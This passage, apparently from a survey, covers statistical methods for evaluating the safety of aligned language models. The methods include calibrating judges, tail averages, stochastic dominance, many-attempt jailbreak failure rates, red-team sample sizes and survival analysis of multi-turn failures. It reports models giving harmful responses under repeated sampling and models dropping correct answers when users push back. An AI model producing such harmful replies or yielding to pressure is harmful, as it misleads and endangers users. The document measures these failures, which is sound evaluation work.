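To fix this, they obtain GPT-5's scores for a small sample, fit an increasing curve that converts the cheap judge's scores into GPT-5's, and average the converted scores. With GPT-5 scores for 5% of the data, this put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. The curve may not fit every system, so they also check a small sample from each. For one system, which was designed to be unhelpful, the curve overstated the mean by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure can correct the cheap judge only toward GPT-5, so the result is no better than GPT-5's own scoring.

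Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, draws a different conclusion from a public sample of the same data. For 480 responses, the scores of the cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, had a correlation of only 0.39 with those of GPT-5, and the cheap judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the responses. Sood argues that such a judge is better at comparing responses than at measuring their quality, and proposes reporting a win rate instead of a mean score. The method takes the difference between the judge's scores for two responses to the same prompt, uses a sample of trusted labels to convert it into a probability of winning, and averages the probabilities over prompts. As evidence, Sood reports that when the cheap judge did not tie, the sign of the difference was right for 73.6% of all pairs that GPT-5 scored differently, and for 84.6% of pairs of responses to the same prompt.

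The evidence that this judge is better at comparing responses than at scoring them is weaker than these percentages suggest. If scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.39 would put about 63% of pairs in the right order. Sood's figure with ties counted as half is 64%, so the correlation and the pairwise order show about the same amount of agreement. The 84.6% comes from 26 comparisons. The judge was right on all 18 that involved the deliberately unhelpful system and on four of the other eight. Comparing scores also can't reveal differences hidden by a ceiling, because two responses that both score 0.85 tie.

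Sood's argument is stronger as a warning about what to claim. A difference of 0.02 between two mean scores means little if most scores are 0.85, while a win rate of 0.65 is easy to interpret on any scale. Sood accepts that safety thresholds and cost-benefit calculations need scores, and that win rates lose information when a judge measures quality well.

### The mean or the mode of a judge's scores

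The probabilities a judge model assigns to each score may contain more information than the single score it prints. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most probable score, or mode, is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 5.4.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested whether the mean agrees better with known preferences. The judges were GPT-4o and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They scored responses separately, scored them in pairs, or picked the better one, and in each setting they either explained their reasoning first or answered immediately. Scores ran from 1 to 9. The test data were 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous.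 A correct prediction earned one point and a tie half a point.

The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored responses separately and without reasoning, using the mean instead of the mode raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of the gain came from ties. The mode tied on 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, and on those pairs the mean was right about 70% of the time. On the other pairs, the mean and mode were about equally accurate.

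Asking the judge to reason first often reduced the benefit of taking the mean. It made GPT-4o's score distributions less than half as wide, so the mean and mode were closer together. For Llama on RewardBench, the mean's accuracy was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without. The paper tested only one style of reasoning prompt in each setting, and no judges trained to express their uncertainty.

These results support using the mean to summarize a judge's scoring of one response. They provide less support for averaging over prompts, because accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher. A judge could rank every pair correctly and still exaggerate the score gaps on some prompts, which would distort a method's mean score without lowering the judge's accuracy.

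### Cut-offs and failure rates

Safety evaluations often turn scores into a failure rate by choosing a cut-off and calculating the share of responses beyond it. A failure rate is also a mean, with each failure scored as 1 and every other response as 0. Using it avoids having to decide how much worse a severity of 9 is than a 4, but the choice of cut-off can change which method looks safer.

Suppose a judge rates the harm of 100 responses from each of two methods on a scale from 0 to 10. Method F has 20 responses rated 4, and method G has 5 rated 9. All the others are rated 0.

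| Method | Mean severity | Failure rate, cut-off at 3 | Failure rate, cut-off at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.80 | 20% | **0%** |
| G | **0.45** | **5%** | 5% |

G looks safer with a cut-off at 3, and F looks safer with a cut-off at 5. The mean favors G. For whole-number scores, the mean is the sum of the failure rates at every possible cut-off:

$$\text{mean severity}=\sum_{k=1}^{10}P(\text{severity}\ge k)$$

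F's failure rate is 20% at each of the first four cut-offs, which adds up to a mean of 0.80, and G's is 5% at each of the first nine, which adds up to 0.45. Because the mean is the sum of these rates, a method with a lower failure rate at every cut-off must have a lower mean. The statistics can disagree only if the methods' failure rates change order somewhere along the scale, which a researcher can check by plotting the rate at each cut-off.

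When the order does change, the mean ranks the methods by giving each step on the scale the same weight. That is reasonable only if each step represents the same amount of harm. If a severity of 9 is 25 times as bad as a severity of 4, rescoring the 9s as 100 raises G's mean to 5.0, far above F's 0.80. This is the medical example again, and here the unadjusted mean favors the method with the grave failures.

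Cut-offs are also more fragile than means when the scores come from a reward model. Wang and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry training loss. The constant cancels in a difference between means, but it can move every response to that prompt across a fixed cut-off. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) examined HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people have rated for helpfulness. They found that differences between prompts accounted for 34–64% of the variation in six reward models' scores, but about 0% of the variation in the human ratings.

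They then used one half of an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, to set a cut-off for each reward model that 30% of responses passed. In the other half, 26–35% passed, but on HelpSteer2, 46–60% passed for five of the six models. Part of this increase may be real, because the two datasets have different responses and raters. They also set a separate cut-off to limit the share of passing responses that were unhelpful. For four of the six models, that share stayed within 5 percentage points of its original value. But the pass rate on one set of prompts does not reliably predict the pass rate on another.

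Wang and colleagues avoid the arbitrary constant by using a different cut-off for each prompt. For helpfulness, they draw 64 responses from the starting model and estimate the reward that 85% of its responses fall below, and a new response counts as good if it scores higher. For harmlessness, the cut-off during training is the score of a stock refusal, such as "I can't answer that". Adding a constant to every score on a prompt moves the response's score and the cut-off by the same amount, so the comparison between them does not change.

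A relative cut-off also has a drawback, because some prompts do receive worse responses than others. If a model gives dangerous answers to almost every request about explosives, a cut-off based on its usual answers will pass many of them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a related effect when they used reward models to select the best 30% of HelpSteer responses from all prompts together. Raw scores selected responses with an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the average score of reference responses to the same prompt lowered the ratings by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Differences in score between prompts therefore contained useful information, although Bradley–Terry training does not require this.

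Training on ratings as well as comparisons can make these differences more reliable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without each prompt's average human rating as a target. The larger model selected responses rated 0.12 points higher when trained with this target, but it ordered responses to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). *WildReward* (2026) used signs of satisfaction in real conversations to train a reward model on one scale for all prompts, and reports more consistent scores across prompts than those of conventional reward models. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, however, the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, no better than those selected by the conventional models.

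## The case for quantiles and worst outcomes

Rare failures barely affect a mean score because the many good responses outweigh them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out how much such failures can matter at scale. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, it will produce one harmful response a day on average. If harmful responses score 0 and all others score 8, the failures lower the mean by eight millionths of a point, and a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly contain none. Someone who cares mainly about rare harm therefore needs a statistic that describes the worst responses.

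### Quantiles and tail averages

Write *Q*(*p*) for a method's quantile at the share *p*. Comparing two methods by *Q*(0.05) shows where the worst twentieth of each method's responses ends, but not how bad those responses are. The tail average measures that, because it is the mean of the worst share *p*:

$$T(p)=\frac{1}{p}\int_0^p Q(t)\,dt$$

In finance, the quantile is called value at risk, and the tail average is called conditional or tail value at risk. The tail average equals the ordinary mean when *p* is 1 and approaches the lowest score as *p* approaches zero.

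The lower quartile and the tail average can rank methods very differently. In the ten-prompt example, method A had the highest lower quartile, but its tail average, the mean of the worst quarter of its scores, is 4.8 because that quarter includes its single 0. B's tail average is 7 and C's is 5, so A drops from first place to last.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats the mean, the tail average and a single quantile as weighted averages of a method's quantiles. The mean weights all quantiles equally, the tail average weights only those in the tail, and a single quantile puts all the weight on one point. Choosing between these statistics therefore means deciding which responses should count.

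A tail average violates only one of Whitfill and Slocum's four conditions, independence. Whether a response belongs to the worst tenth depends on how bad the other responses are, so mixing each of two models with the same third model can change which of the two has the better tail average.

### First- and second-order dominance

A tail average requires a choice of *p*, and a different *p* may favor a different method. Stochastic dominance avoids this choice by requiring one method to be at least as good at every *p*. Method X has first-order dominance over method Y if

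$$Q_X(p)\ge Q_Y(p)\quad\text{for every }p,$$

and second-order dominance if

$$T_X(p)\ge T_Y(p)\quad\text{for every }p.$$

First-order dominance is the condition from the previous section under which one method has a failure rate no higher than the other's at every cut-off. It implies second-order dominance, but the reverse is not true. Suppose that methods H and J each give four responses, sorted here from worst to best:

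| | Worst | Second | Third | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H: score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| J: score | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| H: average so far | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| J: average so far | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.25 |

H is ahead on the two worst responses and J on the two best, so their quantile curves cross and neither method has first-order dominance. But H has second-order dominance, because its tail average is higher throughout.

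If one method first-order dominates another, everyone who prefers higher scores should choose it, however much they value each additional point. If it only second-order dominates the other, this holds for those who are also risk-averse, meaning that each additional point is worth no more to them than the one before. Everyone who is risk-averse in this sense should choose H over J. Someone who can only use responses that score at least 7 is not, and should choose J, which gives such responses half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for H.

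We can't tell from either kind of dominance which method usually gives the better response to the same prompt. Suppose one method scores 8, 4 and 6 on three prompts and another scores 3, 5 and 7. Sorted, the scores are 4, 6 and 8 against 3, 5 and 7, so the first method has first-order dominance. But it loses on two of the three prompts, so the second method has the higher win rate.

Dominance can also leave two methods unranked. If J's two best scores rise from 7 and 9 to 8 and 10, its mean becomes 5.75, higher than H's 5.5, but its worst responses are still worse than H's. Neither method then dominates the other under either order. A mildly risk-averse person would choose J, while a strongly risk-averse one would choose H. Methods A, B and C from the ten-prompt example are also unranked under both orders, so a leaderboard would need another criterion to rank them.

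### IBM's comparison of twelve models

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues at IBM applied these ideas to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2024). They used an existing dataset of 5,000 instructions, each with a reference answer and responses from 12 models, and scored the responses against the reference answers with eight automatic metrics. To combine metrics with different units, they converted each score to its percentile among all the models' responses and took the geometric mean of the eight percentiles.

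Strict dominance is hard to establish from a sample, because one small crossing anywhere on the curves is enough to break it. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measured how far a pair of models departs from it. For first-order dominance of X over Y, the violation ratio is

$$V(X,Y)=\frac{\int_0^1\big(\max\{Q_Y(p)-Q_X(p),\,0\}\big)^2dp}{\int_0^1\big(Q_Y(p)-Q_X(p)\big)^2dp}$$

The violation ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. For H and the original J, the gaps between the sorted scores are 3, 1, −1 and −2, so H's ratio is (1 + 4)/(9 + 1 + 1 + 4), or one third. The IBM study used thresholds of 0.25 and 0.4, and H would "almost" dominate J only at 0.4. The second-order version compares the areas under the quantile curves up to each *p* instead of the quantiles themselves.

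To avoid choosing a threshold, the researchers also averaged each model's violation ratios against all its rivals. They tested the differences between models by resampling the data 1,000 times, and combined the pairwise results into one ranking with a Borda count. They compared this with a ranking by mean win rate. The table shows where Flan-T5, an instruction-trained model from Google, ranked among the 12 models.

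| Ranking rule | Combined metrics | Metrics ranked separately, then merged | Scores from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 6th | 5th | – |
| First-order dominance | 11th | 8th | 12th |
| Second-order dominance | 12th | 12th | 11th |

Nitsure and colleagues conclude that mean win rate is a risky way to rank models because it ignores how bad the losses are. Flan-T5 won often enough to reach the middle of the table, but its worst responses were very poor. On the combined metrics, switching from mean win rate to second-order dominance changed the rank of every model except the leader, Open Assistant. Flan-T5 fell six places, and no other model moved more than three.

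The researchers report that second-order dominance agreed better than mean win rate with ChatGPT's judgments. However, they also used second-order dominance to rank the models on ChatGPT's scores, which may have favored their method. Their ranking tables include no mean win rate on those scores, so it is unclear whether Flan-T5 would have done well by that measure too. The 12 models also came from different developers and had different starting points, so the study shows that the statistic can change a model's rank a lot, but not that it changes which alignment method looks best.

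The averaged violation ratio gives every model a rank, but it loses the guarantee that makes strict dominance persuasive. Under strict dominance, a whole class of people agrees with the ranking. The improved version of J has a higher mean than H, and the relaxed first-order test ranks J first. The relaxed second-order test ranks H first, because H's second-order violation ratio is below 1%. A mildly risk-averse person would still prefer J and would have no reason to accept the second-order ranking.

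### Training for the tail

Chittepu and colleagues later used dominance to train aligned models. They started from Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback that maximizes a helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost of responses below a limit. A model trained on people's judgments of which response is more harmful assigns this cost. Their method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model, and can give extra weight to the responses with the highest costs. They applied both methods to the same three-billion-parameter model, with the same reward and cost models, and repeated the training three times.

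The version of RAD that targeted the tail average had a tail cost 56.6 lower than Safe RLHF's (standard deviation 10.4 across runs), but its mean cost was 12.5 higher (standard deviation 2.8). The two differences are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared. Changing only the statistic changes which method looks safer, with Safe RLHF ahead on mean cost and RAD ahead on tail cost.

The cost model also classified more of RAD's responses as safe, 97% against 93% for Safe RLHF. One possible reason for RAD's worse mean is that Safe RLHF lowered the cost of responses that were already safe, which would improve its mean but do little to prevent harm.

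Other results from the study are less favorable to tail statistics. A version of RAD that targeted a single quantile did not clearly beat Safe RLHF on that quantile, and its results varied widely between runs. In a separate test on harmful prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the version that targeted the tail average won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9%, and tied the rest. The standard deviations were 7 to 8 points, so this is not a clear lead, and RAD's advantage in tail cost may depend on the cost model it was trained against.

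Extreme scores are especially sensitive to the choice of judge. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares two versions of a toxicity classifier on responses from Meta's Llama 2 7B, using the original version in place of human raters. The original gave more very high toxicity scores than the retrained version. A tail average based on the retrained version would therefore make the same responses look safer.

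A researcher must also decide which responses to pool before looking for the worst ones. Chittepu and colleagues pool the costs from all prompts, so a few difficult prompts could account for all of the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier training method that takes the worst share of responses to each prompt separately. That method accounts for models that usually answer a request well but occasionally answer it badly.

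### One attempt and many attempts

Many safety tests record only whether a response is harmful, so every quantile of single-response results is either a pass or a fail. The tail is then easier to describe by how often the model fails when it receives the same request repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the chance that one response is harmful from the chance that at least one of several is.

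Suppose that a model gives a harmful response to a certain prompt with probability *p*, and that each attempt starts afresh. It avoids harm on one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and on all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. Failures across the turns of one conversation need a different calculation, because the turns are not independent.

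A benchmark averages this formula over its prompts, and the result depends on how *p* varies between them. Suppose system S fails 2% of the time on each prompt. System T fails 30% of the time on one prompt in ten and never fails on the rest, so its average is 3%.

| Attempts per prompt | S: prompts with a failure | T: prompts with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **2.0%** | 3.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | **7.6%** |
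| 10 | 18.3% | **9.7%** |
| 50 | 63.6% | **10.0%** |

S looks safer on one attempt and T looks safer from the fourth attempt on. T's failure rate can't rise above 10% however many attempts are made, because it never fails on the other 90% of prompts, but S will eventually fail on every prompt. The one-attempt rate is the right measure if each harmful response does a similar amount of damage and people ask each question once. If a determined person can keep asking and needs only one harmful answer, the many-attempt rate is more relevant.

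Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of this spread in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. They collected 49 responses to each prompt from a safety-trained Llama 2 model under each of 49 settings that controlled how varied its responses were. The one-attempt failure rate stayed near 20% except at the settings with the most variation, but the share of prompts with at least one failure in 49 attempts rose as the responses became more varied. The chance of failure fell on many prompts and rose on others from practically zero to a small positive number. These changes largely canceled out in the average, but even a small chance of failure per attempt adds up over 49 attempts.

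The same paper criticizes a published comparison of two ways of testing a model, which had success rates of 89% and 31%. The first counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, whereas the second used a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts produce at least one harmful response 98% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers sent 160 unaltered prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, again with highly varied responses, and the judge counted at least one response as harmful for 83% of the prompts. They found that many of those prompts asked for nothing clearly forbidden, so the 83% is not a reliable measure of danger.

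Angell and colleagues found that the ranking of two models reversed as they sampled more responses. They gave five models the same 313 undisguised harmful requests and used the same judge throughout. When each model gave only its most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both failed on 1.6% of the requests. With a small number of sampled responses per request, Llama failed at least once on fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. After 10,000 samples, Llama had failed at least once on 74.0% of the requests and Qwen on 63.9%. Both models had gone through safety training, so this is closer to a comparison of alignment methods than IBM's example, though the models also differ in other ways.

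How quickly failures accumulate depends mainly on the prompts with very low failure rates. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model the spread of the failure rate *p* across prompts with a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1. They show that, under this model, the share of prompts with no failure after *N* attempts falls roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>−*α*</sup>. The parameter *α* is small when many prompts have a failure rate near zero, and failures then accumulate slowly. With 100 attempts per prompt, their method predicted the failure rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two testing procedures reversed within 15 attempts.

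Repeated attempts magnify the judge's errors as well as the model's. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses about 63% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) collected 100 responses to each of 50 unaltered requests. A check for refusal phrases counted at least one failure for every request, while a language model judge did so for half of them. Researchers therefore need to know the judge's error rate over the whole set of attempts, not just on one response, before they compare many-attempt rates.

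### How many tests a rare failure needs

The main practical objection to tail statistics is that they use little of the data. The worst 1% of 500 responses is five responses, and replacing one could change the tail average considerably. The problem is worse when a test finds no failures, because the true failure rate may still be well above zero.

If a model's failure rate is *p*, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result at the 95% level is found by setting this probability to 0.05, which gives

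$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule of three, which statisticians use to set an upper limit on a failure rate when a test finds no failures, to red-team evaluations, which try to provoke harmful behavior. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the upper limit is about 0.57%, or one response in 174. For a model that receives a million queries a day, that limit would still allow thousands of harmful responses.

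Kaur also calculates how many prompts a test needs so that a model that sometimes fails has less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. The test needs 299 prompts if the true failure rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. With 520 prompts, a model that fails once in a thousand responses would show no failures 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100 items, which is enough for a failure rate of 1% but too few for 0.1% or 0.01%.

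Comparing two methods takes more data than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur estimates that a researcher needs 3,679 prompts per method. This assumes that each method is tested on different prompts. Alignment studies usually give all methods the same prompts, which can reduce the number needed if the methods tend to fail on the same ones. But prompts written from a shared template provide less information than independent ones. For prompts in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153.

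Sampling several responses to the same prompt raises a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, for which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts (1.2%) produced at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. Because Anthropic reported only the number of prompts with a harmful response, readers can't calculate how often a single response was harmful.

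Clean results still have some value despite these limits. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is substantial evidence. Kaur notes that this is stronger evidence than a single failure would be. But a single failure would also favor the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result favors the lower one by only 1.3 to 1, while a single failure favors the higher one by 1.5 to 1. A single reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful response, whatever its failure rate.

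Researchers can estimate failure rates from fewer samples by making failures more common during testing. Angell and colleagues draw responses from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. They weight each response by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one, so the weighted average still estimates the original model's failure rate. They estimated failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples per request, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

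Failures on untested prompts are harder to predict. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest risk among as many as 90,000 later ones. Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries gave an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for fitting a standard curve to all of them. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request can change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise estimate for one wording may therefore be of little use in predicting the failure rate for another.

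## The case for measuring time to failure

Some models misbehave only after a user has pressed them for several turns. A tester can record whether each conversation ever goes wrong, but this treats a model that fails at the first message the same as one that fails at the tenth. Medical researchers use survival analysis to compare how long patients live under two treatments. The same methods work for conversations, with turns in place of days or years. The repeated attempts in the previous section each started afresh, but a model's replies in a conversation can depend on its earlier ones, so the risk of failure can change from turn to turn.

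### Survival curves, hazards and censoring

Let *T* be the turn at which a conversation first fails. The survival curve *S*(*t*) is the share of conversations still free of failure after turn *t*. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the probability of failing at turn *t*, given no failure before it. The two are linked by

$$S(t)=P(T>t)=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\big(1-h(u)\big)$$

If the hazard is 10% at turn 1 and 20% at turn 2, then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of conversations survive both turns.

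Observation often ends before a conversation has failed, either because the conversation is over or because the test has a fixed limit. Statisticians call this censoring. The tester knows that such a conversation lasted at least so many turns, but not when it would have failed. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses this partial information by estimating the hazard at each turn only from conversations that reached it:

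$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{u\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_u}{n_u}\right)$$

Here *n<sub>u</sub>* is the number of conversations that reach turn *u* without a failure, and *d<sub>u</sub>* is the number that fail at that turn. Suppose that 20 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1, 40 end after turn 2 without failing, and 10 of the remaining 40 fail at turn 3. The estimate for turn 3 is (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 10/40) = 60%. Counting the 40 short conversations as successes would give 70%, and leaving them out would give 50%.

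The estimator assumes that the short conversations would have failed at the same rate as the others if they had continued. That may be false if users leave when they notice a model starting to go wrong. In a test where every conversation runs to the same limit unless it fails, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of conversations that have not failed yet.

### Two methods whose curves cross

Suppose a tester runs 100 ten-turn conversations with each of two methods. Method P fails in 30 conversations, always at turn 1, and Method Q fails in 40, always at turn 9.

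| Method | Surviving after turns 1–8 | Surviving after turns 9–10 | Failed by turn 10 | Mean failure-free turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 70% | **30%** | 7.0 |
| Q | 100% | 60% | 40% | **9.2** |

The last column is the restricted mean survival time, the average number of failure-free turns up to a fixed limit. P has 70 conversations with ten such turns and 30 with none, which averages 7.0. Q has 60 with ten and 40 with eight, which averages 9.2. The same figures come from adding up the survival curve:

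$$\text{mean failure-free turns}=\sum_{t=1}^{10}S(t)$$

P has fewer failures by the end, but Q has more failure-free turns. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a closely related average for comparing models that reach similar final failure rates at different speeds.

The median survival time, the turn by which half the conversations have failed, is undefined for both methods because neither curve falls to 50%, so it can't be used to compare them.

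The statistics disagree because the curves cross. If one method's curve were at or above the other's at every turn, that method would have first-order dominance in time to failure, and neither the failure rate nor the restricted mean could favor the other method at any limit.

Survival curves also cross in real tests. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, put the same 500 three-turn dialogues to eight models. In each dialogue the user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for help with medication. A judge model labels each reply as safe, partly revealing or unsafe. If the first unsafe reply counts as the failure, the study's counts give these curves for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick:

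| Model | Surviving after turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 | Mean failure-free turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **74.2%** | 8.2% | 2.8% | **0.85** |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | **14.8%** | **9.4%** | 0.69 |

By the end, Llama has failed in 90.6% of conversations and Gemini in 97.2%, but Gemini lasts longer on average. Gemini also gives fewer unsafe replies per conversation, 2.03 compared with Llama's 2.22. Both models perform badly, and because they differ in much more than their safety training, this is not a comparison of alignment methods.

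### A trained model and its base

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used survival curves to test an alignment method in *SaFeR-Steer*. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text, first on examples of safe dialogue and then by reinforcement learning against an attacker that adapted its messages to the model's replies. The test dialogues had one to ten turns. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano scored the safety of every reply from −3 to 3, and a dialogue failed at the first score below 2.

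| | 3B base | 3B trained | 7B base | 7B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving after turn 8 (Kaplan–Meier) | 6.0% | 67.7% | 12.9% | **71.2%** |
| Dialogues with any unsafe reply | 82.1% | 32.2% | 67.9% | **28.2%** |
| Dialogues with a failure at the final turn | 55.7% | **2.6%** | 44.3% | 3.4% |

About 18% of the smaller base model's dialogues contain no unsafe reply, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate of its survival after turn 8 is only 6%. One likely reason for the gap is that many dialogues end before turn 8, which gives the model fewer chances to fail. Unlike a plain count, the Kaplan–Meier estimate accounts for these shorter dialogues.

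The survival rate depends heavily on which scores count as failures. GPT-5-nano's instructions assign 0 or 1 to a bare refusal without explanation or alternative, 2 to a refusal that lectures the user, and 3 to a firm and neutral one. With a threshold of 2, a curt "No" to a dangerous request therefore counts as a safety failure. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds. When only scores below 0 (replies that are at least mildly harmful) counted as failures, 80% of the trained model's dialogues survived ten turns, compared with 9% for the base. At the original threshold, the figures were 71% and 4%. When anything below a perfect 3 counted as a failure, they were 42% and 2%. The trained model leads at every threshold, but its survival rate nearly halves between the loosest and the strictest.

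All these measures favor the trained models over their bases, so that result does not depend on when failures occur. Hu and colleagues also say the training shifts failures to later turns, but a higher survival curve is not enough to show this. A model that fails less often has a higher curve even if its remaining failures come just as early. It is also unclear whether measuring timing would change the ranking of rival alignment methods, because the study compares six other methods by the share of dialogues whose average scores pass a threshold, not by survival.

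### Hazard ratios

Medical trials often reduce two survival curves to a hazard ratio, the hazard under one treatment divided by the hazard under the other. The usual way to estimate it is the Cox model, which assumes

$$h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

The baseline hazard *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) can take any shape over time. If *x* is 1 for one method and 0 for the other, the hazard ratio is *e<sup>β</sup>* at every turn. This is the proportional-hazards assumption. When it holds, the curves can't cross because the method with the lower hazard is always ahead, so the hazard ratio is enough to rank the two.

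P and Q completely violate the proportional hazards assumption, because only P can fail at turn 1 and only Q can fail at turn 9. A Cox model fitted to their 200 conversations would give Q a hazard of about 1.1 times P's, which would make the methods look nearly identical even though P fails near the start of a conversation and Q near the end.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, checked the assumption on 36,951 turns of conversation with nine language models, using 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. After a correct answer, the user challenged the model up to eight times with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert who disagrees. A conversation failed when the model first gave a wrong answer, and was censored if it reached the eight-turn limit without one.

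The study's Cox models included a measure of how sharply the meaning of the user's message changed from one turn to the next. Sharp changes were associated with a higher hazard, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o, for example. This effect varied over the conversation (*p* = 0.032), as did the differences between language models in how they responded to such changes (*p* = 0.003). A single hazard ratio therefore gives only an average of these effects over the turns. These tests do not show that any two models' survival curves cross. Establishing that would require comparing the curves directly.

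Li and colleagues obtained better predictions from accelerated failure time models, in which a risk factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure, than from Cox models, in which it multiplies the hazard. The average prediction error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, was about 0.18 for the accelerated models and 0.34 for the Cox models. Some of this advantage is doubtful, because one accelerated model has an error of 0.000 at turn 8. That would mean it predicted perfectly which conversations would still be intact, although its predictions at earlier turns were far from perfect.

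A similar doubt applies to the finding that the total change in the user's messages over a conversation appeared to protect against failure. This total can only grow as a conversation continues, so longer conversations will tend to have larger totals even if the changes don't protect against failure.

The survival curves include only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, so they measure how well models keep to correct answers, not how often users receive them. Different models are therefore measured on different sets of questions. Jamil and Schmitt's results show how such a restriction can change which model ranks higher. DeepSeek v4 Pro gave unsafe advice in 86.6% of all conversations, compared with Llama's 90.6%. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, the figures were 81.9% for DeepSeek and 79.5% for Llama, which puts Llama slightly ahead, though by less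 than the sampling error. The order changes because the second comparison excludes Llama's many failures at turn 1.

Hazards can be used to warn of a failure before it happens, which a final failure rate can't do. Li and colleagues turned one of their models into a monitor that estimated the chance of failure within the next two turns. On 140 test conversations, it raised an alert before the failure in 76% of those that failed, and a false alert in 19% of those that didn't. The median warning came two turns before the failure. The conversations were already finished, so the test doesn't show that acting on the alerts would have prevented failures.

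### Early and late failures among AI agents

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials of a task based on the Stanford marshmallow test. In the original test, children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps in the new task, an AI agent either claimed one marshmallow, which ended the trial, or kept waiting. The agents used models from eight families. The researchers varied whether an agent could see what others did, whether it had to question itself before acting, and what persona it had, such as a child who craves marshmallows.

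The models differed in when they failed. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B failed mostly in the first few steps. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small also had some early failures, but their hazard rose again over the last six steps. GPT-OSS-20B and Devstral-Small had similar numbers of failures in the study's analysis (1,363 and 1,183), so counting failures would hide most of the difference between them. The grouping is less settled for other models. For example, the paper lists Qwen3-235B as consistently reliable in one table and as an early failure in an appendix.

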